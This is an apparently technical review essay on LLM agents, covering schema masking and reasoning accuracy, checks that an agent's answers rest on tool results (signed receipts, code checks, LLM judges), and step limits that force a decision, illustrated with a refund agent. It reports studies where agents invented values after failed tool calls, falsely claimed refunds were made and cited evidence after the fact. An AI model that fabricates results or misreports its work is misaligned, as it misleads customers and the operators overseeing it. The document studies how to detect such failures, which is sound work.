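An agent with only narrow tools has to put every action, and often its final decision, into a fixed format. This makes its work easier for programs to check, but some researchers think it also makes models reason worse. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) argues that following a schema competes with the task for the model's capacity. Lee and colleagues also found losses, but attribute most of them to the instruction to use a format rather than to masking. Nguyen and colleagues argue that masking does no harm if the prompt and the required format are the same with and without it.

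### The first experiment and its flaw

The worry that enforcing a format makes answers worse goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five small models. On reasoning tasks, accuracy usually fell as the format rules became stricter. When asked to join the last letters of four names in JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the `answer` field before the `reason` field in every reply, so it answered before working anything out. On classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better.

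Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the prompts didn't match. One prompt for the JSON condition told Llama 3 8B to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or showing the schema. Kurt reran the letter task with better prompts:

| Prompt | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for free text | 65% | 68% |
| Asks for JSON and shows the schema | 73% | 77% |

Masking helped with both prompts, but comparing the unmasked JSON result (73%) with the masked free-text result (68%) would make it seem harmful. The test used a single small model, and Kurt's company, .txt, develops software for constrained decoding, but the mismatch in the original prompts is a real flaw.

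### Separating the request from the mask

Lee and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid this problem. They tested six open-weight models and four commercial ones on competition maths, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. On the reasoning tasks, each model answered in free text, then with a prompt that requested a format, and then with the same prompt plus masking. The drop in accuracy from the first condition to the second is due to the request, and any further drop is due to the masking. They counted correct answers even when the format was wrong.

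For the open-weight models, this gave 144 combinations of model, reasoning task, format and masking on or off. Accuracy differed significantly from free text in 76 of them, and was lower in 72 of those. On average, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. The request seems to lower accuracy by changing how much the model writes. Of the formatted replies, 71% were shorter than the free-text reply to the same question, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most, in either direction.

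Some effects were larger than these averages. For JSON on the maths problems, the six models lost an average of 6.6 points from the request and a further 4.3 from the mask. The XML grammar may have added to the losses because it banned < and > inside the reasoning, where a model may need them to write an inequality.

Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored almost as well when asked to use a specific format, and sometimes better. The exception was GPT-5.4 nano when masking enforced a format other than JSON. Its maths score in XML fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output covered mainly JSON.

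In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) instead blames the mask for worse answers. The table gives the accuracy of three open-weight models on 200 school maths problems, averaged over five runs. It also gives the overall result from Lee and colleagues' open-weight models for comparison.

| Models | Free text | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (Verma) | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
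| gpt-oss-20b (Verma) | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Verma) | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| Six models, four formats (Lee and colleagues) | 61.5% | 57.3% | 55.7% |

Masking lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 25 points. Yet Nguyen and colleagues found that on problems from the same collection, masking raised the accuracy of the closely related Llama 3 8B from 42% to 72% when it reasoned inside JSON. Their scoring probably explains much of the difference. Without the mask, a program could read only 59% of that model's replies, and they counted the rest as wrong. Published averages are therefore a poor guide for small open-weight models, and a developer has to test the chosen model with the actual schema.

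Lee and colleagues' scoring has the opposite effect, because it doesn't count the benefit of masking making output usable. In their tests, masking raised the share of valid output from 55.7% to 92.2%. If validity and correctness were independent, a program that accepts only valid output would have received a correct answer 32% of the time without masking and 51% with it.

### What the derivation proves

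Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof that masking can't reduce accuracy under certain conditions. It builds on their formula for masked output, under which masking never makes a valid output less likely. If the model has finished its reasoning before it starts the answer, and the correct answer fits the schema, masking can't lower that answer's probability. Masking raises the probability if it removes any token that the model might have written in place of the correct answer's next token.

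A badly designed schema can exclude the correct answer. For example, if a schema allows only refunds of zero or amounts that the tools have returned, a customer who has already been refunded 15.00 can't get the remaining 25.00 unless a tool has returned that figure.

The proof also holds the reasoning fixed. When the schema covers the reasoning too, the mask can change what the model writes before it reaches the answer. Suppose a model works through a problem in full 80% of the time and is then right 90% of the time. Otherwise it guesses, and is right 40% of the time. Its accuracy is

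0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%.

Now suppose the grammar bans a symbol that the full working usually needs, so the model works in full only 30% of the time. Even if masking raises the two success rates to 95% and 45%, accuracy falls to

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 60%.

In practice, a grammar can leave out something the model needs. *CRANE* (2025) presents a method that lets a model reason freely but applies a grammar to the formulas in its reasoning. According to *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), that grammar left out the function `round()`, which some problems needed, and models misused `int()` instead. Nguyen and colleagues accept that when a constraint applies to the reasoning, its effect is indeterminate.

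The third condition is that a correct answer counts as wrong if a program can't parse it. This assumption does most of the work. If the harness would reject the full working in the last example for its banned symbol, those replies were failures already, and masking can only help. But many harnesses are more forgiving. Suppose the right refund is 40.00 and the model's first token settles which of these it writes:

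| Value of `amount` | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| `40.00` (right) | 60% | 86% |
| `"40.00 EUR"` (right, but text) | 30% | 0% |
| `45.00` (wrong) | 10% | 14% |

Masking raises accuracy from 60% to 86% if the harness rejects text, but lowers it from 90% to 86% if the harness can extract the number from the text.

Malformed output can also be a useful warning. In the earlier example of a conditional approval, suppose denial was the right decision. Masking raised the probability of a denial from 36% to 40%, as the proof requires, but it also raised the probability of a wrong approval from 6% to 60%. Without the mask, most of those approvals would have been malformed, and a validator would have stopped them. Masking therefore suits a harness that would otherwise lose a malformed answer, but it is riskier where a failed check leads to a retry or human review.

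### The matched experiments

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on maths and letter-joining tasks, running each prompt with and without masking. The masks enforced the format and also limited the possible answers, for example to exactly four letters. On the school maths and letter-joining tasks, masked output did at least as well as unmasked output in every comparison.

They also separated the mask's two parts, format and length, on the letter tasks. When models reasoned freely and then wrote a JSON answer, enforcing the format alone usually added little or nothing. Llama 3 8B stayed at 53.6% with the format enforced and rose to 71.0% when the mask also required four letters. In one case, the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya"; the four-letter requirement made it write "oyaa".

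Enforcing the format alone helped most where unmasked output was hard to parse. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 23.1% to 86.7% when the model reasoned inside JSON. But the scoring rejected correct JSON wrapped in Markdown code-block marks, which a few lines of code could remove, so part of the measured benefit would disappear with a better parser. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring may seem harsh.

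For the refund agent, the equivalent of the four-letter rule is to limit `decision` to one of three words and `amount` to sums that could be correct. Limiting the values this way is probably a better reason for masking than producing well-formed brackets, provided that the permitted sums include amounts such as the 25.00.

### Reasoning first, schema last

The evidence most consistently favours applying the schema after the model has answered. In this two-step generation, the model answers in free text, and a second call converts the answer to the required format. Tam and colleagues found that this scored almost as well as free text for most models. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it significantly improved results for 42 of 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format, and worsened them for 2. On the science questions, several models scored higher than they did with free text alone,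 so the second call may do more than reformat.

The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. A model with a thinking mode can do the same in one call, by reasoning privately before it replies. Thinking improved 43 combinations but made 11 worse. The method in *Thinking Before Constraining* also needs only one call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and the mask applies only after that. Nguyen and colleagues found this added fewer than 15 tokens.

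Forcing an immediate tool call removes this room for reasoning. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) required GPT-4o mini, an older model, to answer hard maths problems through a tool call. The model wrote only the call's arguments, with no working, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. When it could reason in one turn and submit its answer in the next, it scored 59%.

The refund agent's schema has a similar weakness, because `decision` comes first and `reason` last. Moving `reason` to the front would help a little, but that field is a short message to the customer, not a place for working. The harness should instead let the model reason before each important call, either in a thinking mode or in text that the harness removes before it parses the object:

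```
3   Paid 40.00 (c1). Full refund within 30 days (c2). Refund 40.00.
    issue_refund("A17", 40.00)   -> c3: done
4   Refund of 40.00 made (c3), so the decision is approve.
    {"decision": "approve", "amount": 40.00,
     "evidence": ["c1", "c2"], "reason": "Within 30 days."}
```

The schema applies only to the arguments at step 3 and the object at step 4. The reasoning has to come before both the payment and the final object, because the money has already been sent by step 4. Keeping the reasoning and the structured output in one reply also saves one of the 12 steps. The validator still has to compare the amounts, since a model can reach 40.00 in its reasoning and then write 45.00.

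The model also needs enough tokens for both parts. Fan found that a long schema with many required fields cut Claude Haiku 4.5's score on hard maths from 88.7% to 52.5%, although the same model's score did not fall in Lee and colleagues' tests. Fan had capped replies at 2,048 tokens, and 49% of them reached the cap. With 8,192 tokens, the limit Lee and colleagues used, the score was 84.0%. A schema with a single field for reasoning did not lower the score even at the lower cap.

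### What would settle the question for current agents

There is less evidence on stronger models. In Fan's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did as well with the long schema as without it, but later reruns scored 60% and 63%, which Fan attributes to a change in Anthropic's service. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition maths problems, a difference that could be due to chance. With extended thinking, the gap narrowed to 2.3 points. Fan requested formats but didn't test token masking. Both models are now several versions old.

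Maths problems are also unlike an agent's work. Verma tested single tool calls and found that a schema made no difference to correctness in two models whose calls were already valid. In Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and of correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%. In longer tasks, the number of turns can matter more than the format. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared JSON calls with calls written as code in 14 models. Code did better by 18.8 points on chains of at least 12 calls, because JSON needed an extra turn for every call, but it did no better on short chains.

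A decisive experiment would give current frontier agents the same customer-service tasks under four conditions: free text that a second model converts into tool calls, a schema that is requested but not enforced, an enforced schema, and free reasoning followed by an enforced schema. All four would need the same information in the prompt, the same number of turns and a token limit that almost no reply reaches. Researchers should score each run strictly and leniently, and count wrong payments separately from malformed calls that the harness caught.

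The experiment would also have to be large. In Fan's test of Opus 4.7, the free-text and JSON answers differed in correctness on 13 of 133 problems. At that rate, reliably detecting a two-point difference in accuracy would take about 1,900 tasks per condition, nearly seven times the 278 that Sankar and colleagues used to test LEANGUARD.

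## Can a check that an answer rests on a tool result be trusted?

A schema can require the refund agent to list its evidence, but it can't ensure that the evidence supports the decision. Even the semantic constraint accepts a wrong refund of 45.00 if the agent cites a different order that was also for 45.00.

### Five demands on a citation

The claim that an answer rests on a tool result can mean several things, and the stricter versions are harder to check.

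| Demand | How the refund agent could fail it | Can code decide? |
|---|---|---|
| The cited call happened. | It cites c7 in a run with three calls. | Yes, by looking in the trace |
| The call succeeded. | It cites a `get_order` call that returned no price. | Yes, if the tool reports its failures |
| The result concerns the right entity and time. | It cites another customer's order, or a record that predates an earlier refund. | Yes, if the record has an order number and a date |
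| The quoted value matches. | It approves 45.00 when the record has 40.00. | Yes for copied values; for calculated ones, the harness has to repeat the calculation |
| The conclusion follows. | It approves a full refund when the policy allows half. | Only as far as the policy can be written as code |

The semantic constraint tests only that the call happened and the value matches. Checking that the call succeeded and that its result is for the right entity and time takes little extra code, but depends on what the tools report.

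In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, call tools that never returned a usable value. They counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value anyway or invented a reason for withholding one. No answers were dishonest when the tool returned an error status, but 45.3% were when the status was "ok" and the value read "[REDACTED]". Adding a sentence to the prompt that required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. A harness can read that statement, but it could be wrong because the model writes it. It is safer to have `get_order` return an error whenever the price is missing or unreadable.

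*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) checks entity and time by comparing each document an agent fetched with an access policy and a cut-off date. If the question is what an employee could have known on March 5, a report from March 12 can't support the answer, even if the report is accurate. GroundEval also tests claims that something doesn't exist. The developer lists the places where the item would be, and the program measures how many of them the agent searched. The refund agent makes such a claim whenever it assumes a customer has had no earlier refund. An empty result supports the claim only if the tool searched the right records.

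Matching values is easy when both sides are structured fields but unreliable when they are text. The checker in *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) searches the final answer for identifiers, quotations and whole numbers of at least two digits, and rejects the answer if any of them is missing from the tool results. This takes about 2.5 microseconds. But the checker accepts the digits anywhere in the results, so a refund of 45.00 could pass because the order number was A1745. Gupta also points out that the matching text may concern a different entity, that an invented claim may contain nothing to match, and that a call to a tool with "update" in its name counts as evidence of an update even if the call failed. The refund harness should instead compare `amount` with the price field of the right order, as numbers.

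*AgentLTL* similarly requires every identifier, file path and number in the answer to appear in some tool output. A refusal passes automatically because it contains nothing to look up. Telling models to answer only from retrieved evidence raised the share of answers that passed, but for the larger models most of the gain came from refusals. The refund agent's semantic constraint has the same loophole. A denial always has an amount of zero, so the constraint accepts every denial, including one to a customer who is owed 40.00. The harness should therefore require a denial to cite the order and the policy as well.

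### Receipts

To establish that a call happened, the harness needs a record that the model can't write. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, calls this a receipt and describes a system named NabaOS that checks an agent's claims against its receipts:

1. The model requests a tool call, and the harness runs it.
2. The harness writes a receipt. For each tool, the developer specifies which fields of the output count as facts, such as names, prices and dates. Ordinary code copies them out, with no model involved.
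3. The harness signs the receipt with an HMAC, a short code that nobody can compute without a secret key. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but never the key.
4. The model writes its answer and labels each claim with a receipt identifier and a type. The types include direct tool output, inference, an outside source and the absence of results.
5. The harness looks up each identifier, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the receipt. For an inference, it checks only that the premises are there.

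The receipt for the refund agent's first call could look like this:

```
id            c1
tool          get_order
input hash    fingerprint of {"order": "A17"}
output hash   fingerprint of the complete order record
result count  1
facts         order A17; paid 40.00; delivered 9 days ago
time          14:02:07, took 150 ms
signature     HMAC of the id, tool, both hashes and time
```

If the model cites a call that never ran, the lookup finds no receipt. If it leaves out a call that did run, there is a receipt that no claim refers to. For instance, if the result of c2 allows a refund of only half the price and the agent cites c1 alone, the unused receipt for c2 would draw attention to the omission. However, an agent can have good reasons to ignore a result. In the third failing run, for example, eleven receipts would record only that the policy service was busy.

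The signature in Basu's formula doesn't cover the result count or the facts, although the accompanying text says that changing the count would invalidate the signature. A harness that keeps the original output can make up for this by extracting the facts again, because the signature covers the output's hash. For the refund agent, an ordinary log outside the sandbox would work nearly as well, because the same harness writes and reads it. Signatures matter more when receipts pass through other programs or an auditor reads them later. Even then, a signature can't correct a fact that the system extracted wrongly before signing.

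Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 invented agent responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. A third had no planted errors, and the rest each contained one of six types of error, with 200 examples of each type.

| Planted error | What exposes it | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never ran | No receipt has that identifier. | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | The result count is above zero. | 91.3% |
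| A wrong value | The facts differ. | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | The result count differs. | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool result | The facts don't contain the claim. | 82.3% |
| A web source the agent never opened | There is no receipt, or fetching the page again fails. | 78.4% |

NabaOS raised false alarms on 4% of the clean responses and added about 12 milliseconds per response, with no extra model call. A classifier trained on features of the text caught 68% of the errors, with 10% false alarms. Asking the model twice and comparing its answers caught 45% and took 3 to 5 seconds. Basu puts NabaOS's overall detection rate at 91%, but the six rates in the table average 87%. Weighting doesn't explain the difference, because each type has the same number of cases.

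A lookup always catches an identifier that doesn't exist, so the undetected fabricated calls presumably come from the step before it, where the program works out which call a sentence refers to. Models followed the labelling instruction in only 85% to 92% of responses. The refund agent's `evidence` field avoids most of this problem because the schema forces the model to name its calls. The test also has no cases of omitted calls, so it gives no detection rate for them, and real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

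### Testing whether the conclusion follows

Code can test some conclusions, such as the size of a refund, which the refund gate checks. The `reason` field is harder to test. Suppose it reads "You returned the headphones within 30 days." The number 30 appears in c2, so a program that matches numbers accepts the sentence. But c1 records only the price and the delivery date, and neither result shows that the customer has returned anything.

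Developers use models for this kind of check. An entailment model estimates whether one text supports another. *GSAR* (2026) describes the main versions. HHEM, a small trained classifier from Vectara, labels an answer as hallucinated or not, given a source. RAGAS splits the answer into single statements, has an LLM judge test each one, and reports the share that the source supports. FaithJudge also uses an LLM judge, but shows it human-labelled examples of hallucinations. *GSAR* objects that such scores don't specify what a system should do at a given score, and that they give every supported statement the same weight. A message that gives a customer three trivial true statements and a false refund amount would score 75%.

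Judges make enough mistakes that a single verdict is weak evidence. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), GPT, Grok and Gemini models judged whether answers had adopted a planted false claim. Depending on which model judged and which wrote the answer, the judges caught 78% to 91% of the adopted claims, and 78% to 94% of their alarms were correct. Of 209 false alarms, 176 were for responses that pointed out a conflict in the evidence or declined to answer. A judge like this might therefore reject the refund agent's escalations, which are often the right response to conflicting records.

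Average scores can hide such errors. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and human raters score how well a student-advice chatbot's answers rested on the passages it had retrieved. GPT-5.4's average was 1.67 out of 2 and the humans' was 1.63, but they agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a kappa of 0.40 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A guardrail acts on individual answers, so the kappa is more relevant than the averages.

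The choice of model can matter more than the method. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested judges on agent runs, some with planted faults such as ignored tool results. A judge that examined each step flagged none of the clean runs when it used a 14-billion-parameter model, but all of them when it used an 8-billion-parameter model. A judge that assessed only the outcome flagged 33% of the clean runs.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that report success when they have failed. In one case, an airline agent told a customer it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. Agents falsely reported success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs on τ²-bench. The best score among five LLM judges, all now older models, was an AUROC of 0.65 for telling these runs from real successes. AUROC is the chance that a judge ranks a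 random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Confident closing messages misled the judges, but hiding those messages didn't raise the best score above 0.65. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83.

The refund harness can query the payment service to check whether the money was sent, so it doesn't need a judge or a classifier for this.

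### When the tool's own wording misleads

Every check so far treats the tool's output as an accurate description of what the tool did. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) tested that assumption on a research assistant for a historical archive. One of the assistant's tools returned at most 20 documents and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". The archive had 4,772 documents for the year 1920. The tool had worked as designed, but its wording omitted the limit, so an agent that reads only the wording can't know about the other 4,752.

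Jeffries collected four kinds of omission from this system and built ten cases of each. Each case had one fixed tool result and two descriptions of it, one misleading and one clear. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every case five times with each description, for a total of 1,200 answers. Two models graded the answers against lists of forbidden claims written in advance, and a person settled their disagreements. The agent results below leave out eight cases that Jeffries used to refine the grading.

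In a separate test, three verifier models judged one prepared false answer per case, again with each description of the tool result. Only the description changed, so any change in the verdicts must come from its wording.

| What the misleading wording left out | Agents' unsupported answers, misleading → clear | False answers that verifiers accepted, misleading → clear |
|---|---|---|
| How much text the tool had searched | 100% → 8% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
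| That the list of results was incomplete | 62% → 0% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% → 20% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% → 94% | 18 of 30 → 14 of 30 |

The verifiers could spot the errors under the right conditions. Jeffries took 46 false answers that agents had written about search coverage and incomplete lists, and varied the question and the evidence. Verifiers that saw only the misleading tool output accepted 96% when asked whether the answer was supported and 98% when asked whether it was correct. When the missing facts were added, they accepted 61% as supported and none as correct. A judge therefore needs the relevant facts and must be asked whether the answer is correct, not just whether it is supported.

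Clear wording hardly helped with identifiers. The archive numbered its documents and page scans separately, and almost every document number was also a valid scan number for an unrelated item. When users asked for a scan number that wasn't in the output, agents gave them the document number, even when it was labelled as one. Only 7 of 120 answers with the clear wording said that the scan number was missing. Jeffries concludes that code has to enforce the distinction. For the refund agent, `issue_refund` could accept only identifiers with an order prefix and reject customer numbers.

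The cases come from known faults in one system, so these rates don't show how common the problem is. The agents also got one tool result and had to answer at once, whereas a deployed agent could search again. The clear descriptions contained instructions as well as facts, such as a warning not to tell the user that a word was absent, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the facts.

Still, the result shows a limit of receipts. The archive's tool fetched 20 records, so a receipt would have recorded a count of 20 and confirmed the false total. The remedy is for tools to report what they searched, whether they cut the list short and which values are estimates. Jeffries wrote a short prompt that asks a coding agent to look for such omissions in a system's source code. The agent found one in OpenClaw and one in Hermes, two popular open-source agent systems.

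### Code, judges, or both

Some researchers want to leave models out of these checks. Flynt argues that a judge can't verify who had access to a document, or when, unless someone supplies the access rules and dates in machine-readable form, and that code can then apply them directly. Code also gives the same trace the same score every time, so a change in the score must come from the agent. In Flynt's main example, an agent said a page didn't exist without fetching it. Two LLM judges scored the answer 0.85 and 0.90 out of 1, while the program detected the missing fetch. However, the judges saw only the question and the answer, not the tool calls. The example is a good argument for checking the trace, but it doesn't show that a judge with the trace would have missed the error.

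*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by giving code and an LLM checker the same information about the same runs, in which agents had to respect a user's requirements. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, the code caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement and the LLM checker caught 59.0%. Model errors still affected the code's results, because a model had first turned the user's request into the list of conditions that the code tested. When the code was given a correct list, no violating decision got through.

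Checks written in code can also be too strict. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write programs to check agents' work on 222 tasks. The programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones, and most of the wrong rejections came from programs that accepted no solutions. Some of the agents that wrote these programs had never confirmed that a correct solution would pass. A team that uses a model to write validators should therefore test each one on an output that should pass as well as one that should fail.

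People who favour using a model for this check argue that code tests only an answer's words and numbers, not its meaning. The comparison in *AgentLTL* gives this some support. On 1,917 answers about where to find functions in code repositories, the matching rule accepted 20.9% as grounded, while an LLM judge that read the whole trace accepted 6.4%. *AgentLTL* interprets this as the judge applying the same requirement plus a stricter one, which would mean the rule accepted every answer the judge did. But the two methods agreed on only 77.6% of answers, which implies that both accepted just 2.5% and that the judge accepted about 4% that the rule rejected. At least one of the methods was therefore often wrong, and the figures don't establish which.

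The most practical approach is to use code to check everything it can and a judge model only for the rest. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) does this for agents that had to read a set of files and report on them. Code checks the trace to see whether the agent opened every file. In the 774 runs where it hadn't, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the agent had admitted the gaps. Each judgment was repeated eight times, and the verdict was unanimous in 91% of these runs. The verdicts are therefore repeatable, but they can still be wrong. *VERITYGATE* (2026) found a similar division in written summaries of data. After one round of corrections, the strongest model's 150 summaries contained one wrong number and no wrong evidence or entities. Most of the remaining failures broke rules about what type of claim the evidence allows.

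Judges do better with narrow questions. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a single all-purpose judge with specialised judges, each checking one aspect of a run, such as tool calls or consistency with earlier steps. On 59 runs, the specialised judges found 95% of the 281 errors people had labelled, while the single judge found 55%. Those figures don't count false alarms, and the specialised judges agreed with people on about 73% of their scores.

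For the refund agent, the harness could take the relevant text from the receipts and ask:

```
RULE     Full refund within 30 days of delivery.         (c2)
RECORD   Order A17, paid 40.00, delivered 9 days ago.     (c1)
REASON   "You returned the headphones within 30 days."
Does the rule or the record, or both together, establish
every fact in the reason? Answer yes or no.
```

The correct answer is no, because nothing records a return. The judge's input leaves out the customer's message, which could contain instructions, and the agent's own account of how well it did. As with Sapien's narrow questions, the judge's answer should be able to stop an output but not override the checks in code.

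A judge has to be shown all the evidence that a claim needs. In *MuninAI* (2026), a judge gave no credit to correct claims that two passages supported jointly. The claim that the customer is entitled to a full refund follows from the delivery date in c1 and the 30-day rule in c2, so a judge that saw only one of them would reject it.

### Support and truth

An answer can pass all of these checks and still be false. If a clerk recorded the price as 45.00 when the customer had paid 40.00, an answer that promises a refund of 45.00 can cite a real, successful call about the right order, quote it accurately and follow from the policy. In Basu's tests, 1.3% of the claims with the highest trust rating were wrong, mostly because the tool's own data was wrong. A second tool that reads the same database would return the same wrong price, so to catch the error the shop has to compare the order record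 with an independent source, such as the payment service's record of the original charge.

An answer can also be correct without resting on a tool result. In *AgentLTL*, about half of the two larger models' answers were correct but contained details that no tool had returned, probably because the models remembered well-known code. The refund agent can't remember a customer's order, but it can copy the price from the customer's message, in which case the refund is correct only if the customer remembered the price correctly.

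A citation can also be accurate even though the model didn't use the cited document to reach its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then looks for a document to cite. The document supports the answer, but the model would have given the same answer without it.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how often copied words change which passage a model cites. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence of the answer into a passage that the model hadn't cited for it, and ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change,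 it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Citations moved in this way for about 14% of sentences on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third, and 3% on questions based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that developers had trained to search for correct answers did no better overall.

Developers can run a similar test on the refund agent by changing a tool result and repeating the run from that point. The headphones arrived 9 days ago, so if c2 is changed to allow refunds within 7 days instead of 30, the agent should refuse the refund. If it still approves the refund and cites c2, that policy didn't determine its decision.

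## Must an agent always reach a decision, and how can that be enforced?

Evidence can only be checked once the agent has given an answer. In the third failing run, the policy service was still busy at step 12 and the agent had delivered nothing, so there was no amount to compare and no citation to look up. A program that can only block actions can prevent a wrong payment, but it can't produce the decision the shop also needs.

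### "Never" and "eventually"

A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, and a liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined both exactly in 1985. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run ends, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it.

- In a safety property, every run that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
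- In a liveness property, every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies the rule.

"The agent never refunds more than the customer paid" is a safety property, because once the agent has refunded 45.00 on a 40.00 order, nothing later in the run can undo the violation. "The agent eventually decides" is a liveness property. However many steps the agent has taken, it could still decide at the next one, so no finite trace can show that the rule was broken. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "exactly one decision" combines "at most one", which is safety, with "at least one", which is liveness.

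A gate can enforce a safety property by stopping the run just before the bad event, but it can't make an agent reach a decision. If the gate lets the run continue, the agent may never decide, and if it halts the run, the agent can't decide. Agent-C, for example, can only end the run with an error if a required call is missing at the end.

A deadline makes the rule checkable. Let d(i) mean that the agent delivers a decision at step i. The two versions of the rule are

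eventually decides: d(i) for some i ≥ 1

decides in time: d(i) for some i ≤ 12.

A trace of 12 steps without a decision violates the version with the deadline, so a program can detect the violation by counting steps. But neither detecting the violation nor halting the run at step 11 gives the customer a decision. To enforce the rule, the harness must be able to add an event to the run. If it adds `escalate` itself whenever the model hasn't decided in time, every run that the harness completes contains a decision.

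An agent for diagnosis in Traditional Chinese Medicine, which Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, has a rule of this kind:

□(PRESCRIBE ⇒ ◇(REVIEW ∨ ABORTED)).

Here □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", so a review or an abort must follow every prescription. Liu and colleagues call this a safety invariant, but by Alpern and Schneider's definition it is a liveness property, because a missing review could still come later. Their software can still enforce it, because timeouts keep the consultation from stalling and an abort counts as an acceptable ending. A program can also check the rule on a finished log, because no steps can follow.

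### From a step limit to a default decision

The shop can combine four mechanisms, each of which covers a gap left by the one above it in the table.

| Mechanism | What it ensures | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Step budget: the harness stops the loop after 12 replies. | The loop ends, as long as each call in it ends. | There may be no decision. |
| Required final tool call: a run can end only through a tool named `submit_decision`. | The agent can't finish with a message such as "I'll look into this." | The model may never call the tool. |
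| Final turns without other tools: the harness offers only `submit_decision`. | The model can't use these turns for another lookup. | The reply may be empty or cut short, or the validator may reject it. |
| Harness default: ordinary code delivers `escalate`. | There is a decision whenever the harness itself keeps running. | Nobody has judged the case yet. |

For the refund agent, the loop could look like this:

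```
def run_case(case):
    prompt = start(case)
    for step in 1 to 12:
        tools = [submit_decision]
        if step < 10:
            tools = tools + [get_order, get_policy, issue_refund]

        reply  = model(prompt, tools, time_limit = 60 seconds)
        prompt = prompt + reply

        for call in reply.tool_calls:
            if call.tool not in tools:
                prompt = prompt + "That tool is no longer available."
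            else if call.tool == submit_decision:
                errors = validate(call.args, trace)
                if errors is empty:
                    return deliver_once(case, call.args)
                prompt = prompt + errors
            else:
                prompt = prompt + gate_and_run(call, time_limit = 20 seconds)

        if reply.tool_calls is empty:
            prompt = prompt + "Call a tool. You may escalate at any time."

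    return deliver_once(case, {
        "decision": "escalate", "amount": 0,
        "evidence": successful_lookups(trace),
        "reason": "A member of staff will review your request."})
```

The lookups and payments end after step 9, which leaves steps 11 and 12 for retries if the validator rejects the decision at step 10. In the third failing run, the policy service would still be busy then, and the model could only submit a decision, most sensibly to escalate. If it instead sent three invalid decisions, the harness would escalate the case without another model reply, so the decision would still arrive within 12 steps.

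The final turns should let the model write some reasoning before it calls the tool, because forcing an immediate tool call sharply lowered accuracy in Fan's maths test.

`deliver_once` writes the decision to a database that accepts only one per case, so a restart can't send the customer a second decision. The harness can crash before it reaches the last line, so the shop needs a separate scheduled job that uses `deliver_once` to escalate any case without a decision after, say, ten minutes.

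The default decision can also come after a refund has been paid. If `issue_refund` succeeds at step 9 and the model then fails to submit a valid decision, the default object will show an amount of zero even though the customer has already received 40.00. The harness should therefore attach the payment record to the case, or the staff member who reviews it may pay the refund again.

### What a step limit proves

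Qin Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, proves that a step limit does end an agent's loop. λ_A is a small formal language for agent programs, and the computer program Coq has checked the proof. The language writes the loop as fixₙ e, where e is one round and n is the number of rounds left. If v is the agent's current state, the rules are

fix₀ e v → v

fixₙ e v → e (fixₙ₋₁ e) v, for n > 0.

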